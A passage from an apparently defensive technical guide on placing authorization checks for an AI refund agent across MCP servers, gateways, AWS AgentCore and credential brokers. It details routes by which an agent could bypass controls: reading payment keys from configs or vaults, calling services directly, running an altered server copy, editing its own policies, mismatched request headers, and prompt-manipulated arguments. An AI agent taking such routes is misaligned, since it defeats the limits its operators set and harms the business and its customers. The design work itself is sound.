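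If the shop moves the payment key into the gateway, the nightly bookkeeping script loses its copy. The script can then send its requests through the gateway under its own identity, with a rule that lets it read payments but not refund them. The payment service's broad key cannot be limited in this way, so the script would have less authority than it has now.

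## Checks inside the MCP server

A gateway receives the order number A-1073 only as text. The MCP server has to match that text to a payment, so it can look up who bought the lamp, what they paid and whether the shop has already refunded them. A check inside the server can use these facts, and it also applies to calls that bypass the gateway.

### Checking the order as well as the call

The shop's refund tool could run steps like these before it uses the payment key:

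```
start a database transaction
  find order A-1073 and lock it
  refuse if the order belongs to a different customer
  refuse if the amount is above 50 euros
  refuse if the amount exceeds what the customer paid, less earlier refunds
  record a pending refund
end the transaction
call the payment service
```

The lock handles two requests for the same lamp arriving together. Without it, both could find no earlier refund, and the shop would pay twice. A gateway that only read the shop's records would have this problem. The server records the refund before it pays, so if it crashes between the two steps, an employee finds a pending entry to sort out.

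The server can also check the exact number it is about to send to the payment service. A gateway's policy could fail to catch a change of unit from cents to euros, but the server can convert the amount before comparing it with the limit of 50.

The database may not contain every refund, though. If an employee refunds the lamp by hand on the payment service's website, the server will refund it again unless it first looks up the original payment in the payment service.

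Identifying the customer can be harder. The model writes the call's arguments, so a customer number in them may come from a stranger's message. *Why MCP security is different* notes that MCP does not inherently carry the user's identity from the application to the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar danger with handles. A handle is an identifier, such as a shopping cart ID, that a server gives out and later receives back as an ordinary argument. The guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing each handle under a user ID from a verified token. The shop could check order numbers the same way if the token identified the customer. If the agent uses one token for all customers, the shop's website has to send the server the logged-in customer's identity in a form the model cannot change, such as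 a signed statement.

### A call to a remote server

A remote MCP server receives its calls over the web, usually on a different machine from the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, applies OAuth to such servers. The shop's first refund would go as follows:

1. The MCP client sends a request without a token. The server replies with status code 401 and the address of a document that names its authorization server.
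2. The client asks the authorization server for a token and names the MCP server as the intended recipient. If the agent acts for a user, the user approves the access in a browser.
3. The client sends the refund call with the token.
4. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server. The intended recipient is called the token's audience.
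5. The MCP server looks up the order and decides whether to allow the refund.
6. If the refund is allowed, the MCP server calls the payment service with the shop's payment key, which the client never receives.

The July revision covers the first four steps in detail. The client must name the intended server, even if the authorization server ignores the name, and must send the token with every request. The MCP server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. If the service behind it also uses OAuth, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a separate token from that service's authorization server. If the MCP server and that service share an authorization server, token exchange can supply the separate token. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed authentication and authorization in Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a new token that names the resource,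 the MCP client and the MCP server.

Step 5 is up to the shop. The standard has no rule about which refunds to allow.

The scheme is optional, and its requirements bind only servers that adopt it. A server with no authorization still conforms to MCP, and a web server that supports authorization "should" follow these rules, which in standards language allows exceptions.

Several of the July changes protect step 2. A client may deal with many authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick the client into handing over a login code that a legitimate server had issued. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that clients must now check the issuer's name whenever the reply includes it. The July revision also ended MCP's sessions, so each request is self-contained, which suits a server that checks every call.

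### Why the server must not pass the client's token on

MCP forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received from the client to the service behind the server.

Suppose the payment service used OAuth, and the shop built its refund server as a relay. The agent would send a payment token with each call, and the server would check the amount and forward the token. But because the agent would hold a token that the payment service accepts, it could bypass the server's check by sending a 400-euro refund request straight to the payment service.

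The Model Context Protocol lists this bypass among the risks of passthrough. The payment service's log might also record a refund under the wrong program, which would make an investigation harder. The payment service might also treat the token as already validated by the MCP server when it was not.

The audience check prevents a related attack. Suppose the agent also uses another company's parcel-tracking server, and both servers rely on the same authorization server. The tracking company receives a valid token with every call. If the refund server accepted any valid token, someone at the tracking company could use that one to request refunds. With the audience check, the refund server rejects the token because it names the tracking server as its audience.

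The protection depends on how each server is set up. Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* documents a setting, `allow_any_audience`, that skips the check. It is off by default, and Apollo advises using it only if the operator trusts every token that the configured authorization servers issue.

### Local servers and their keys

A local MCP server runs on the same computer as the harness, which usually starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). Under both the July revision of the Model Context Protocol and the previous one, stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of following the OAuth rules.

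WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes MCP authorization as a way for an agent to act for a user without holding a long-lived API key. That description applies to the OAuth flow for remote servers. A local refund server would still need the shop's long-lived payment key, which it would usually get from the harness's configuration file.

The local server normally runs under the harness's user account, so a shell tool without a sandbox exposes the key. A command could read the configuration file or, on Linux, often the server's environment variables. It could also start a second copy of the server with the 50-euro check deleted.

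The Model Context Protocol recommends running local servers in a sandbox with few privileges, and using stdio so that only the client can send them messages. The sandbox mainly protects the computer from a malicious server, and stdio mainly protects the server from unwanted callers. Neither hides a key from a command that can read the configuration file. To hide it, the shop has to run the server and store its key under an account the agent's commands cannot use. The simplest way is usually to put the server on another machine and connect to it as a remote server.

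A local server can be adequate for an agent that has only named tools, provided none of them can read files or run code.

### What a scope can and cannot limit

An OAuth token usually carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of access. The shop's agent might have a token with the scope `refunds:write`. From this scope, the MCP server can conclude that the agent may use the refund tool, but not that it may refund 400 euros on order A-1073. Model Context Protocol's list of common mistakes includes relying on a token's scopes without further authorization logic in the server.

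Scopes are fixed before the call, and Olivier gives two other reasons why they are not enough. The first is that scopes describe categories, so a company would need thousands of them to express rules about individual records. The second is that OAuth issues the token to the agent and has no standard place to name the person the agent is serving. This second reason depends on how the agent signs in, because a token can identify both the user and the program after the user approves access in a browser. It does apply to the shop's support agent, which signs in under its own identity and serves hundreds of customers.

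The shop could define a narrower scope such as `refunds:up-to-50`. The server would still have to compare each amount with 50, and no scope could record that the shop had already refunded the lamp.

An MCP server can also ask for more scopes during a task. If a token lacks the scopes a call requires, the server can return status code 403 and list them. The required scopes may depend on the call's arguments. A 400-euro refund could therefore require `refunds:large`, and the authorization server could grant that scope only after a manager agreed. But MCP clients are supposed to request new scopes together with the ones they had before, to avoid losing permissions. The agent could then use `refunds:large` for the next customer, until the token expired. An approval for one refund should instead be a record of the order and the amount, which the server checks in step 5 and accepts only once.

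According to Model Context Protocol, the July revision also lets a server answer a call by asking for input, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. A database company plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. It's a good safeguard against mistakes, but a manager's approval has to reach the server some other way, because the answer comes through the harness and the person chatting with the shop's agent is the customer.

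A server can also receive broader tokens than it needs. If its first 401 reply names no scopes, clients request every scope in its published list. The shop should therefore name the scopes in that reply and keep the published list short.

### How COAZ turns a tool call into a policy question

AuthZEN does not specify where each argument of a tool call belongs in the policy question. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposed in February that each tool declare the placement of its own arguments. The proposal is called COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN".

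The OpenID Foundation announced in June that the AuthZEN working group had approved COAZ as an official draft. At the end of July, in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) presented two newer drafts, a general framework for any protocol and a version for MCP. In the notation of their July example, the shop's refund tool could declare:

```json
{
  "evaluation": {
    "subject": { "type": "identity", "id": "$token.sub" },
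    "action": { "name": "$tool.name" },
    "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "$params.order" },
    "context": {
      "agent": "$token.?client_id",
      "amount_eur": "$params.amount_eur"
    }
  }
}
```

The enforcement point replaces each expression that begins with a dollar sign with a value from the token or the call, then sends the query to the decision point. Either a gateway or the MCP server can act as the enforcement point. A client may also query the decision point in advance, but the server cannot rely on the result the client reports.

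One call can require several permissions. The February draft gives the example of a tool that copies a file, which needs permission to read the original and to write to the destination. The enforcement point checks both permissions and lets the call proceed only if both are granted.

The February draft also requires the enforcement point to fail closed, which means it must refuse the call if the decision point is unreachable or it cannot evaluate an expression. If a developer renamed `amount_eur` and forgot to update the declaration, refunds would stop. With the gateway policy described earlier, the same kind of change could have removed the limit.

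The expressions in the February draft can use only the call's arguments and the token's contents, so the order's owner and refund history have to come from another source.

Software that does not support COAZ ignores the declaration. If neither the gateway nor the server reads it, the authorization check it describes does not run, and only any other controls in place, such as scopes, protect the call. The February draft recommends that companies confirm that at least one enforcement point on the path reads the declaration.

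The declaration also gives the tool's author influence over the policy. In one example from February, a declaration labels transfers above 10,000 as highly sensitive. If the company's policy relies only on that label, the tool's author sets the threshold. An enforcement point can check that a declaration is well formed, but it can't easily detect that an important argument is missing.

### The working group's objections

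Members of the working group argued about the February proposal on the group's mailing list in March 2026, under the subject *Updated COAZ proposal*. Auto De Medeiros (2026), of Bloomberg, considered a tool called `get_file`. A server could check whether the user may call `get_file`, with the file's path as a detail, or whether the user may read that particular file. Auto De Medeiros preferred the second check because most MCP tools give access to existing systems that already have permissions for their files and records. COAZ supports this check, and Auto De Medeiros thought it served an important purpose.

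The criticism was that COAZ covered only tool calls and defined no standard authorization queries for MCP's other operations, such as listing tools or fetching prompts. Tulshibagwale (2026) replied that only tools matter for most MCP servers, and that the proposal already used the tool's name as the default action. A decision point could base its answer on that name alone if it needed no finer detail.

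Babeanu (2026) wanted the group to agree first on how to translate an MCP message into an AuthZEN request. Babeanu considered publishing that translation in tool definitions secondary and thought it belonged in a separate profile for MCP. Besozzi (2026) recommended not changing MCP's format for tool definitions, since a change would need validation from the MCP community and support in its SDKs, some of which did not yet support existing extensions. Tulshibagwale replied that publishing the translation in tool definitions did not change the format in a way that required the community's validation.

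The July drafts address the first criticism by setting a default question for every MCP method, so an enforcement point can check a call even if the tool declares nothing. They also separate the general framework from the MCP version, which partly does what Babeanu asked for. But a tool that needs a more specific question must still declare it in its input schema, so Besozzi's concern about support in the software kits remains. COAZ must pass two more stages of approval before it becomes a final standard.

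A default question based on the tool's name would not be enough for the shop's limit, so the refund tool would need its own declaration.

### Servers from many authors

The shop wrote its own refund server, so it can add the order check and test it. A company that connects its agents to 30 MCP servers may have written only a few of them. Each of the others has its own code and release schedule, and may have no place to add a rule. A gateway can apply one policy to all 30, but it has less information about each record.

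Third-party servers can also change after the company has reviewed them. According to *Why MCP security is different*, the operator of a remote server can rewrite its tool descriptions at any time without any action from the user. A local server changes only when the user installs an update, but few users inspect its contents first.

If the shop gave its payment key to a second MCP server, perhaps one for accounting, that server would need the same refund limit. Otherwise an agent connected to both could make the large refund through the accounting server.

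The refund server can also become a confused deputy between customers. If it didn't check who owned an order, a customer could get the agent to refund somebody else's purchase, and the payment service would accept the refund. A server for a service like GitHub can avoid some of this risk by using each user's own token, because GitHub then applies that user's permissions. The refund server can't do the same, because customers have no accounts with the shop's payment service.

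MCP servers that obtain tokens for many users have their own confused deputy problem, which Model Context Protocol describes. Suppose a server uses one fixed client ID with an outside service and lets any MCP client register. Once a user approves access, the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser and skips the approval page for that client ID from then on. An attacker registers a client and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and acts as the user. MCP therefore requires such a server to get the user's consent for each client before sending the user to the outside service.

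### Checking at both the gateway and the server

The February draft of COAZ calls it redundant for a gateway and a server to both consult the decision point about the same call. The second check adds little if both send the same question based on the same facts and every call passes through the gateway. But if an agent finds the server's address and can connect to it directly, the server's check is the only one that runs.

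The gateway and the server are more useful when they check different things. Auto De Medeiros suggested that one check might establish whether a user may use MCP at all, and another whether the user has permission for the underlying record. In the shop, the gateway could confirm that this agent may request refunds of up to 50 euros, and the server could confirm that order A-1073 belongs to the customer and has not already been refunded. The server should still repeat the check against the 50-euro limit, which adds almost no work and covers any caller that bypasses the gateway.

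The server also needs to reject any request whose header and body name different tools. Otherwise, a gateway that reads only the header would let a refund through if the header named a harmless tool and the body contained `refund_payment`.

### The refund agent with a check in its MCP server

For this placement, the answers to the five questions depend on where the server runs. The second column assumes the agent has an unsandboxed shell tool.

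| | Remote server | Local server under the agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the check run? | On a machine the agent cannot alter | On the agent's machine, where its commands may alter the check |
| What can it see? | The amount, the order's owner and earlier refunds, but not the conversation | The same, if it can reach the shop's records |
| Who holds the payment key? | The server | The server, but the agent's commands may be able to read the key |
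| What happens to a 400-euro refund? | The server refuses it and can give a reason | The server refuses it, but a command may bypass or change the server |
| What if the agent calls the payment service directly? | The service rejects the request because it has no key | The refund succeeds if a command can use the key and reach the service |

The reason for a refusal may not reach the model. COAZ returns a denial as a protocol error with an optional message, and whether the model receives that message depends on the harness. A server that does its own check can avoid this by returning the refusal as an ordinary tool error.

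## Checks built into the platform that runs the agent

A gateway or a remote MCP server can stop a 400-euro refund only if the agent has no other way to make it. That depends on which keys are in the agent's environment and which addresses it can reach. An agent platform, the service that hosts the agent, creates this environment and can restrict it before the agent's first action. It can also assign the agent an identity, store credentials outside that environment and check each tool call.

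A company can assemble the same controls from separate products, as Olivier did with a sandbox and agentgateway. They are easier to connect on a platform, where one operator runs them all. The gateway can identify an agent because the same operator started it, and the vault can release a key to the gateway but not to the agent.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has all these parts. How well they protect the shop's refund limit depends on settings that AWS leaves to the customer.

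### A refund on AgentCore

AgentCore Runtime hosts the agent, and AgentCore Gateway connects it to tools. AgentCore Identity includes a vault for API keys and OAuth tokens. The component that decides which tool calls may pass is called Policy, and it left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A refund would go through these parts as follows:

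1. The shop deploys its agent on the runtime, which creates a workload identity for it.
2. A customer opens a chat. The runtime checks the customer's login token before it passes the request to the agent.
3. The model proposes a refund, and the harness sends the call to the gateway with a token that identifies the agent.
4. The gateway checks the token, then evaluates the policy using the caller's identity and the call's arguments.
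5. If the policy allows the call, the gateway fetches the payment key from the vault, using its own permissions, and attaches it to the request.

Each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that AWS destroys when the session ends, so one customer's agent can't read temporary files left by an earlier customer's conversation. But AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* leaves the business deploying the agent to record, in its own software, which session belongs to which user. If the shop's website accepted any session number a visitor sent, a stranger could continue somebody else's chat.

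### An identity the agent did not choose

By default, a caller of Tuskira's gateway names its own profile, so an agent could pick the managers' profile. AgentCore avoids this by creating the identity at deployment. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains that the runtime then associates that identity with the agent. The shop can refer to the identity in its access rules.

A newer feature, in preview since late 2026, makes the identities more specific. Companies often run several programs under one AWS role (a named set of permissions), and services could not easily tell those programs apart. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, the service that runs each program now attests to what it is running, and AWS assigns the program an identity on that basis. The logs can then show which agent took an action.

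The program proves its identity to outside services with a short-lived credential in the format defined by SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The signed-token version lasts at most one hour, and the certificate version lasts 12 hours by default, according to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026).

The refund server also needs the customer's identity to know whose order it may refund. According to AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway*, the gateway can exchange the customer's token for a new one that names both the customer and the agent. If the shop's customers log in through a compatible identity provider, the refund server can compare the customer named in that token, which the model cannot change, with the owner of the order.

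AWS applies the same approach to its own databases. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example in which sales and finance staff use the same agent, and the database returns only records for the user's department. The document search in the example is weaker because it relies on a filter at the application level. AWS recommends separate document collections for companies that need stricter isolation.

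This protection fails if the shop sends the user ID as plain text in a header. The runtime accepts the ID, but AWS does not verify it with the identity provider. AWS recommends signed tokens for production and warns that a user ID supplied by the client could let one user impersonate another.

### A rule that caps refunds at 50 euros

AgentCore's policies are in Cedar, the language Pappas used for a check in the harness. If the shop's agent signs in under the name `refund-agent`, this rule allows it to make refunds of up to 50 euros:

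```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___refund_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the gateway's identifier>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount_eur <= 50
};
```

The first part names the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway. The conditions after `when` check the caller's name, which comes from the signed token, and the amount, which comes from the model's tool call.

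A refund of 400 euros does not match this rule. If no other rule matches either, the policy engine denies the call, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. A `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. Saltzer and Schroeder advise denying by default, but agentgateway's built-in rules do not deny by default. AWS warns that AgentCore's gateway also denies every tool call if it lacks permission to consult the policy engine.

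However, each new permission adds to the existing ones. If a colleague later writes a rule that lets all support software use the refund tool, a 400-euro refund will go through. The shop can prevent this by adding a `forbid` rule for amounts above 50 euros. Managers would then need an exception in the `forbid` rule or a separate tool.

Small details of a rule also matter. AWS's example is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its condition is `amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The comparison in the shop's rule works only if the tool declares the amount as a whole number. To refund 39.90 euros, the tool would have to declare the amount as a general number, which, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore converts to a decimal type. The last condition would then be `context.input.amount_eur.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("50.0"))`.

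People who do not know Cedar can describe a rule in ordinary language and have a language model translate it into Cedar. In lab notes by chaosreload, translating a refund limit took about 17 seconds. AgentCore then checks that the rule refers to real tools and arguments, and converts it into a formula that software can analyse. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, this analysis finds rules that can never match, rules that always match, and prohibitions that cancel a permission.

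The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and somebody narrows the exclusion to orders for more than 200. The added condition makes the policy look stricter, but the comparison shows that it is more permissive, because an order for 73 limited-edition products now gets the discount. The comparison can't detect that somebody typed 500 euros instead of 50, because either amount makes a sensible rule.

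### What the rule cannot check

The rule can use only the caller's identity and the tool call's arguments, so it has the same gaps as other gateway policies.

AWS's article on Cedar includes a rule that refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The model supplies that date as an argument of the call, so a customer could mislead it into supplying a later one. The rule also uses the current time, although AWS's schema documentation lists the call's arguments as the only context available. The shop should therefore keep the order check in its refund server, which can read the real order date.

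### Whether the agent can avoid the gateway

An agent on the runtime can reach a tool without going through the gateway unless the customer prevents it. AWS calls the gateway a checkpoint that the language model can't circumvent, but says in the same article that enforcement applies only to traffic routed through the gateway. AWS's description is accurate for a model that can only propose calls to the gateway's tools, but not for an agent whose code or commands can open their own connections.

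Four settings decide the matter for the shop.

| Setting | Leaves a way around the check | Closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Network mode of the runtime | Public, or private with a general route to the internet | Private, with outbound rules for the few services the agent needs |
| Permissions of the agent's role | The role can call the refund tool directly or read the payment key | The role can call the gateway and the model |
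| Access rule of the refund server | Any caller with a valid credential may connect | Only the gateway's role may connect |
| Mode of the policy engine | `LOG_ONLY` | `ENFORCE` |

The default network mode is public, which AWS describes as an environment with internet access, suitable for less sensitive uses. The customer can instead attach the runtime to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network within AWS. An agent there has no internet access by default, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*. The customer can add internet access by routing traffic through a NAT gateway, which is unrelated to AgentCore Gateway and does not read tool calls. If the shop adds such a route for one harmless website and leaves the outbound rules broad, the agent can also reach the payment service.

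AWS warns that, in either network mode, any code in the microVM can obtain temporary credentials for the agent's role from a local address. An agent with a shell tool can therefore do anything the role permits. If the role may call the refund tool directly, the agent can bypass the gateway with those credentials. If the role may also edit policies or change the gateway's settings, the agent could remove the limit. AWS's command-line tool generates broad permissions, which AWS advises against using in production.

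If the shop hosts its refund server on the runtime, it can also block the route at the server by attaching a rule that accepts calls from the gateway's role and explicitly denies all others. AWS describes this kind of rule as a way to make callers go through a gateway to reach an agent, but it works for a refund server as well.

AWS offers a `LOG_ONLY` mode for testing, in which the engine evaluates every call and records the decision but does not enforce it. A 400-euro refund would succeed, and the engine would log that the policy would have denied it.

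In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service with stricter defaults. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service denies access to all tools and network destinations until a team approves them. Greenlight also searches for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access and shows which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. The gateway or a separate open-source sandbox enforces the approved rules.

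### When the vault gives out the key

AWS recommends its vault for keeping credentials out of an agent's code and logs, but the agent may still be able to read them. AWS's *GetResourceApiKey* describes a vault operation that returns a stored API key as text to any caller with the right permission. If the agent's role has that permission, a command run in the microVM can fetch the payment key and print it. The agent could then reveal the key in its reply to a customer, even if its network has no route to the payment service.

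The gateway needs this permission to attach the key, but the agent does not. The gateway also needs permission to read the underlying entry in AWS's general store for secrets, so the shop has to deny the agent both permissions. AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* explains how to restrict access to named agents. For the payment key, it is better to allow only the gateway.

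The gateway's own role needs the same care because all tools that rely on it share its permissions. AWS calls these permissions the upper bound for what any authorized caller can do through the gateway, and it recommends separate gateways for tools of different sensitivity. The shop could put refunds behind one gateway and order tracking behind another, so that a mistake in the tracking rules would not expose refunds.

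AWS's newer IAM Credential Broker, in preview since 29 November 2026, raises the same question. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that the broker keeps the original credentials and, with OAuth, gives the agent's code only a short-lived token. This corresponds to Hartman's minting. But the broker also supplies API keys to programs, and the shop's payment service accepts only an API key. Supplying that key looks more like lending, so the gateway remains the safer way to use it.

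AWS has built a stricter design for purchases. The Paypers' *AWS adds agent checkout via AgentCore payments* describes a feature that requires the buyer to approve the exact items and total, and keeps a signed record that the agent can't change. The buyer enters card details in the payment provider's own form, and AgentCore stores the merchant's credentials for that provider. Buyer approval suits purchases because the buyer's money is at risk. It wouldn't protect a shop issuing refunds, since a dishonest customer would approve a 400-euro refund.

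### Where other platforms keep the credential

Google's Agent Runtime also gives each deployed agent its own identity in SPIFFE format. Google ties the agent's access tokens to a certificate, so a copied token should be useless elsewhere, much as with DPoP. Keys for outside services are kept in a separate credential store. If the agent's own software fetches a key from that store, the key passes through the agent's environment, and the shop faces the same question as with AWS's vault.

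Anthropic's managed agents separate the harness from the sandbox in which the agent's commands run. Anthropic keeps users' OAuth tokens for MCP tools in a vault that commands in the sandbox can't read, and a proxy outside the sandbox attaches the tokens to calls. For code repositories, Anthropic instead uses the repository's token to copy the code and set up git when the sandbox starts. If git's configuration contains the token, a command may be able to read it, so the token should give access to only that repository.

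Cloudflare leaves more of the work to the developer. Its outbound Workers are small programs that run outside the sandbox and receive the web requests leaving it. The key can stay with them. Since a Worker is ordinary code, the shop could write one that reads the amount, blocks refund requests above 50 euros and attaches the payment key to the rest. The shop would have to maintain that code, including the part that recognises every form a refund request can take.

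NVIDIA's OpenShell is open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, and a company can operate it on its own machines. For model calls, a router outside the sandbox holds the key, removes any credential the agent sent and adds the real one, so the agent can't read the key. OpenShell provides other credentials as environment variables when it creates the sandbox, and any command can normally read those. In the safer design, the variables contain only placeholders, as in Docker's sandboxes, so the agent can't read the real values. A version or setting that put the real values there would expose them. The company can check which it has by printing the variables from inside a sandbox.

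### What the shop gives up

A platform that supplies the identity, network, vault and policy is hard to leave. Cedar is open source, but the shop's rule refers to AgentCore's types and to one specific gateway, and AgentCore does not let customers define their own types. To move to another platform, the shop would have to rewrite the rule, store the key again and rebuild the network restrictions. It would also have to retest the whole setup, because the new platform may have different defaults even if the rule's wording stays the same.

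The shop could still move its agent elsewhere and keep using AWS's gateway, because AWS lets customers create identities for agents they host themselves. The shop would then be responsible for the agent's network and for any keys in its environment.

A company with agents on several platforms has to keep several sets of rules consistent. ServiceNow (2026), which sells software for managing company processes, warns that policies can drift apart between platforms and is testing a product that synchronises its own rules with AgentCore's. ServiceNow stands to gain from this warning, but the problem is plausible. If the shop lowered its limit to 30 euros on one platform and forgot to change it on the other, customers using the second agent could still get 50 euros.

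Some tools also fall outside the policy. AgentCore's rules cover the gateway's tools, so they do not check a function inside the agent's own code. An agent could also use AgentCore's browser tool to open the payment service's website with an employee's login and make a refund by filling in a form, without making a refund call for the policy to check.

Finally, the shop has to trust AWS with the payment key, the authorization decisions and the logs. AgentCore can assign authorization decisions and credential delivery to different roles, as Hartman recommends, but AWS operates both. This adds less risk for a shop that already keeps its customer records with AWS. A small shop might also make more mistakes running its own gateway and broker than configuring AWS's service.

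### The refund agent on a platform

The table compares two ways of setting up AgentCore for an agent that can run commands. Both have the 50-euro rule in `ENFORCE` mode.

| | Private network, restricted role | Public network, role that can read the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the check run? | In AWS's gateway, outside the agent's microVM | In the same place |
| What can it see? | The caller's identity, the amount and the order number, but not the shop's records | The same |
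| Who holds the payment key? | The vault, which releases it only to the gateway | The vault, which also releases it to the agent |
| What happens to a 400-euro refund? | The gateway refuses it | The gateway refuses it if the call comes through the gateway |
| What if the agent calls the payment service directly? | It has neither the key nor a route | The refund succeeds |

Neither arrangement covers the nightly bookkeeping script if it runs on the shop's own server with its own copy of the payment key. AWS controls the network of the agents it hosts, but not a script on another machine.

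## Closing the remaining routes around the check

A second copy of the payment key, such as the one the bookkeeping script uses, does not weaken the refund limit if the agent cannot read it, if the agent's environment cannot connect to the payment service, or if the service no longer accepts that copy. The shop can test each condition, whereas "no other path to the tool" is too vague to test. The shop should aim for all three, because any one of them could be set up wrong.

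Hartman reaches similar conditions from experience with cloud access security brokers, products that companies place between their staff and the cloud services they use. These products have the same weakness as a credential broker, because they control nothing if users can reach the service another way. Hartman draws three lessons from them:

- The agent must have no access to the vault. It needs to lack a network route to the vault, permission to read secrets, and access to files that store credentials.
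- The network should block direct calls from the agent to any service behind the broker, because a compromised agent will not cooperate by sending its requests the right way.
- The company should compare the service's log with the broker's log and investigate any call that did not come through the broker.

The second lesson conflicts with Hartman's preference for minting. An agent with a minted token calls the service directly, so the firewall has to leave that route open. Any other key the agent finds for the same service will then work too. If the broker proxies the calls instead, only the broker needs the route.

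### Restricting the agent's environment

Both systems in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) let agents run any code, with excessive privileges and unrestricted access to files and the outbound network.

A safer approach is for the operator to start with an environment that has no network connection and add only the routes the job needs. This is a strict form of egress control, which limits the destinations an environment can reach. Anthropic describes a container with networking turned off that can reach the outside only through a local channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy can restrict connections to listed domains, add credentials and log the traffic. The list should be short, because the agent can send data to any domain on it.

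*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies the same approach to Kubernetes, software for running containers across many machines. The network blocks all traffic by default, and the agent can reach only the address lookup service, the gateway and one model provider. Separate sandboxes for running code usually get no outside access. The agent can't reach Kubernetes' control interface, so tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for it and make the changes.

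Files and environment variables need the same treatment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each component that runs code a restricted view of the files, a controlled set of variables, and no credentials unless the operator explicitly grants them. For the shop, it is safer to start with an empty environment and copy in what the agent needs than to copy an employee's machine and delete the secrets. A file missed during deletion may give the agent a key, whereas a file missed when building from empty stops the agent from working.

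An environment that contains no credentials can still get them from the machine it runs on. Many cloud machines, like AgentCore's microVMs, supply temporary credentials through a metadata service at a local address, which containers on the machine may be able to reach. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon prevents this in a service that runs sandboxes for training coding agents. Before the agent's code starts, a separate program installs network rules that block the metadata service and other outbound traffic. The agent's code cannot change these rules. The sandboxes also receive no Kubernetes identity token.

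In a live check, however, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet. Only a modified version of the software installed the rules that block outbound traffic, so the label had no effect elsewhere. The service now refuses the label unless it also installs those rules. Yan and colleagues also found that an unrelated container could send commands into sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked. They fixed this by requiring a separate token for each sandbox and restricting incoming connections.

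### Making the service reject other credentials

The service can cover agents in every environment by rejecting all credentials except the broker's. In the formula for effective authority, K is then empty at that service for every other key, wherever the key is. Restricting only one environment would not cover an agent that a colleague starts on a laptop the next day.

The Sovereign Execution Broker, designed by He and Yu, applies this approach to changes to cloud infrastructure. On AWS, an organisation-wide rule denies high-risk changes to everyone except the broker and the temporary sessions it creates. The agent's own role can only read information and submit proposals. On Kubernetes, only the broker's account may create, change or delete protected objects, and a second check rejects any change that does not refer to a valid approval in the broker's records.

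The broker receives a signed certificate for an approved action and a request to carry it out. Besides comparing the two and rechecking the target's current state, it requires six conditions to hold:

- The signature on the certificate is valid.
- The certificate has not expired.
- The policy has not changed since the approval.
- Nobody has revoked the approval.
- Nobody has used the certificate before.
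- The service, or a proxy under the broker's control, can enforce every limit in the approval.

The broker enforces the single-use condition by recording the certificate's one-time number in a database before it acts, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use one approval for the lamp. The last condition is another reason for the shop to use a proxy.

In tests of a prototype, the broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds on AWS. Checking the target's current state and obtaining temporary credentials took most of that time. A revocation took up to 5.2 seconds to have full effect. On AWS, the broker peaked at 240 requests per second, after which AWS began refusing requests for more temporary credentials.

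He and Yu also ran 1,000 cases in each of nine security scenarios, such as altered requests, reused certificates and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker blocked every unauthorized change, though some of the failures were simulated. All nine scenarios test how the broker and its proxy handle requests, but none has an agent calling the cloud directly with its own credential. The safety proof covers that case by assuming that the agent has no standing credentials for production changes and that the service rejects everyone outside the broker's path. A company that adopts the design therefore has to test those assumptions itself. He and Yu concede that the necessary rules are complex to set up and maintain in an existing system.

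The shop's payment service cannot distinguish the broker from anyone else who has the key. The shop can still get much the same protection by creating a new key, storing it only in the broker and revoking the old one, so that every forgotten copy stops working. Before the shop revokes the old key, the bookkeeping script has to start sending its calls through the broker, or it will stop working too. If the payment service can restrict a key to certain network addresses, the shop should allow only the broker's address.

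### Comparing logs and planting decoys

Hartman's third lesson covers the routes that the shop has missed. Any refund that appears in the payment service's log but not in the broker's log did not go through the broker.

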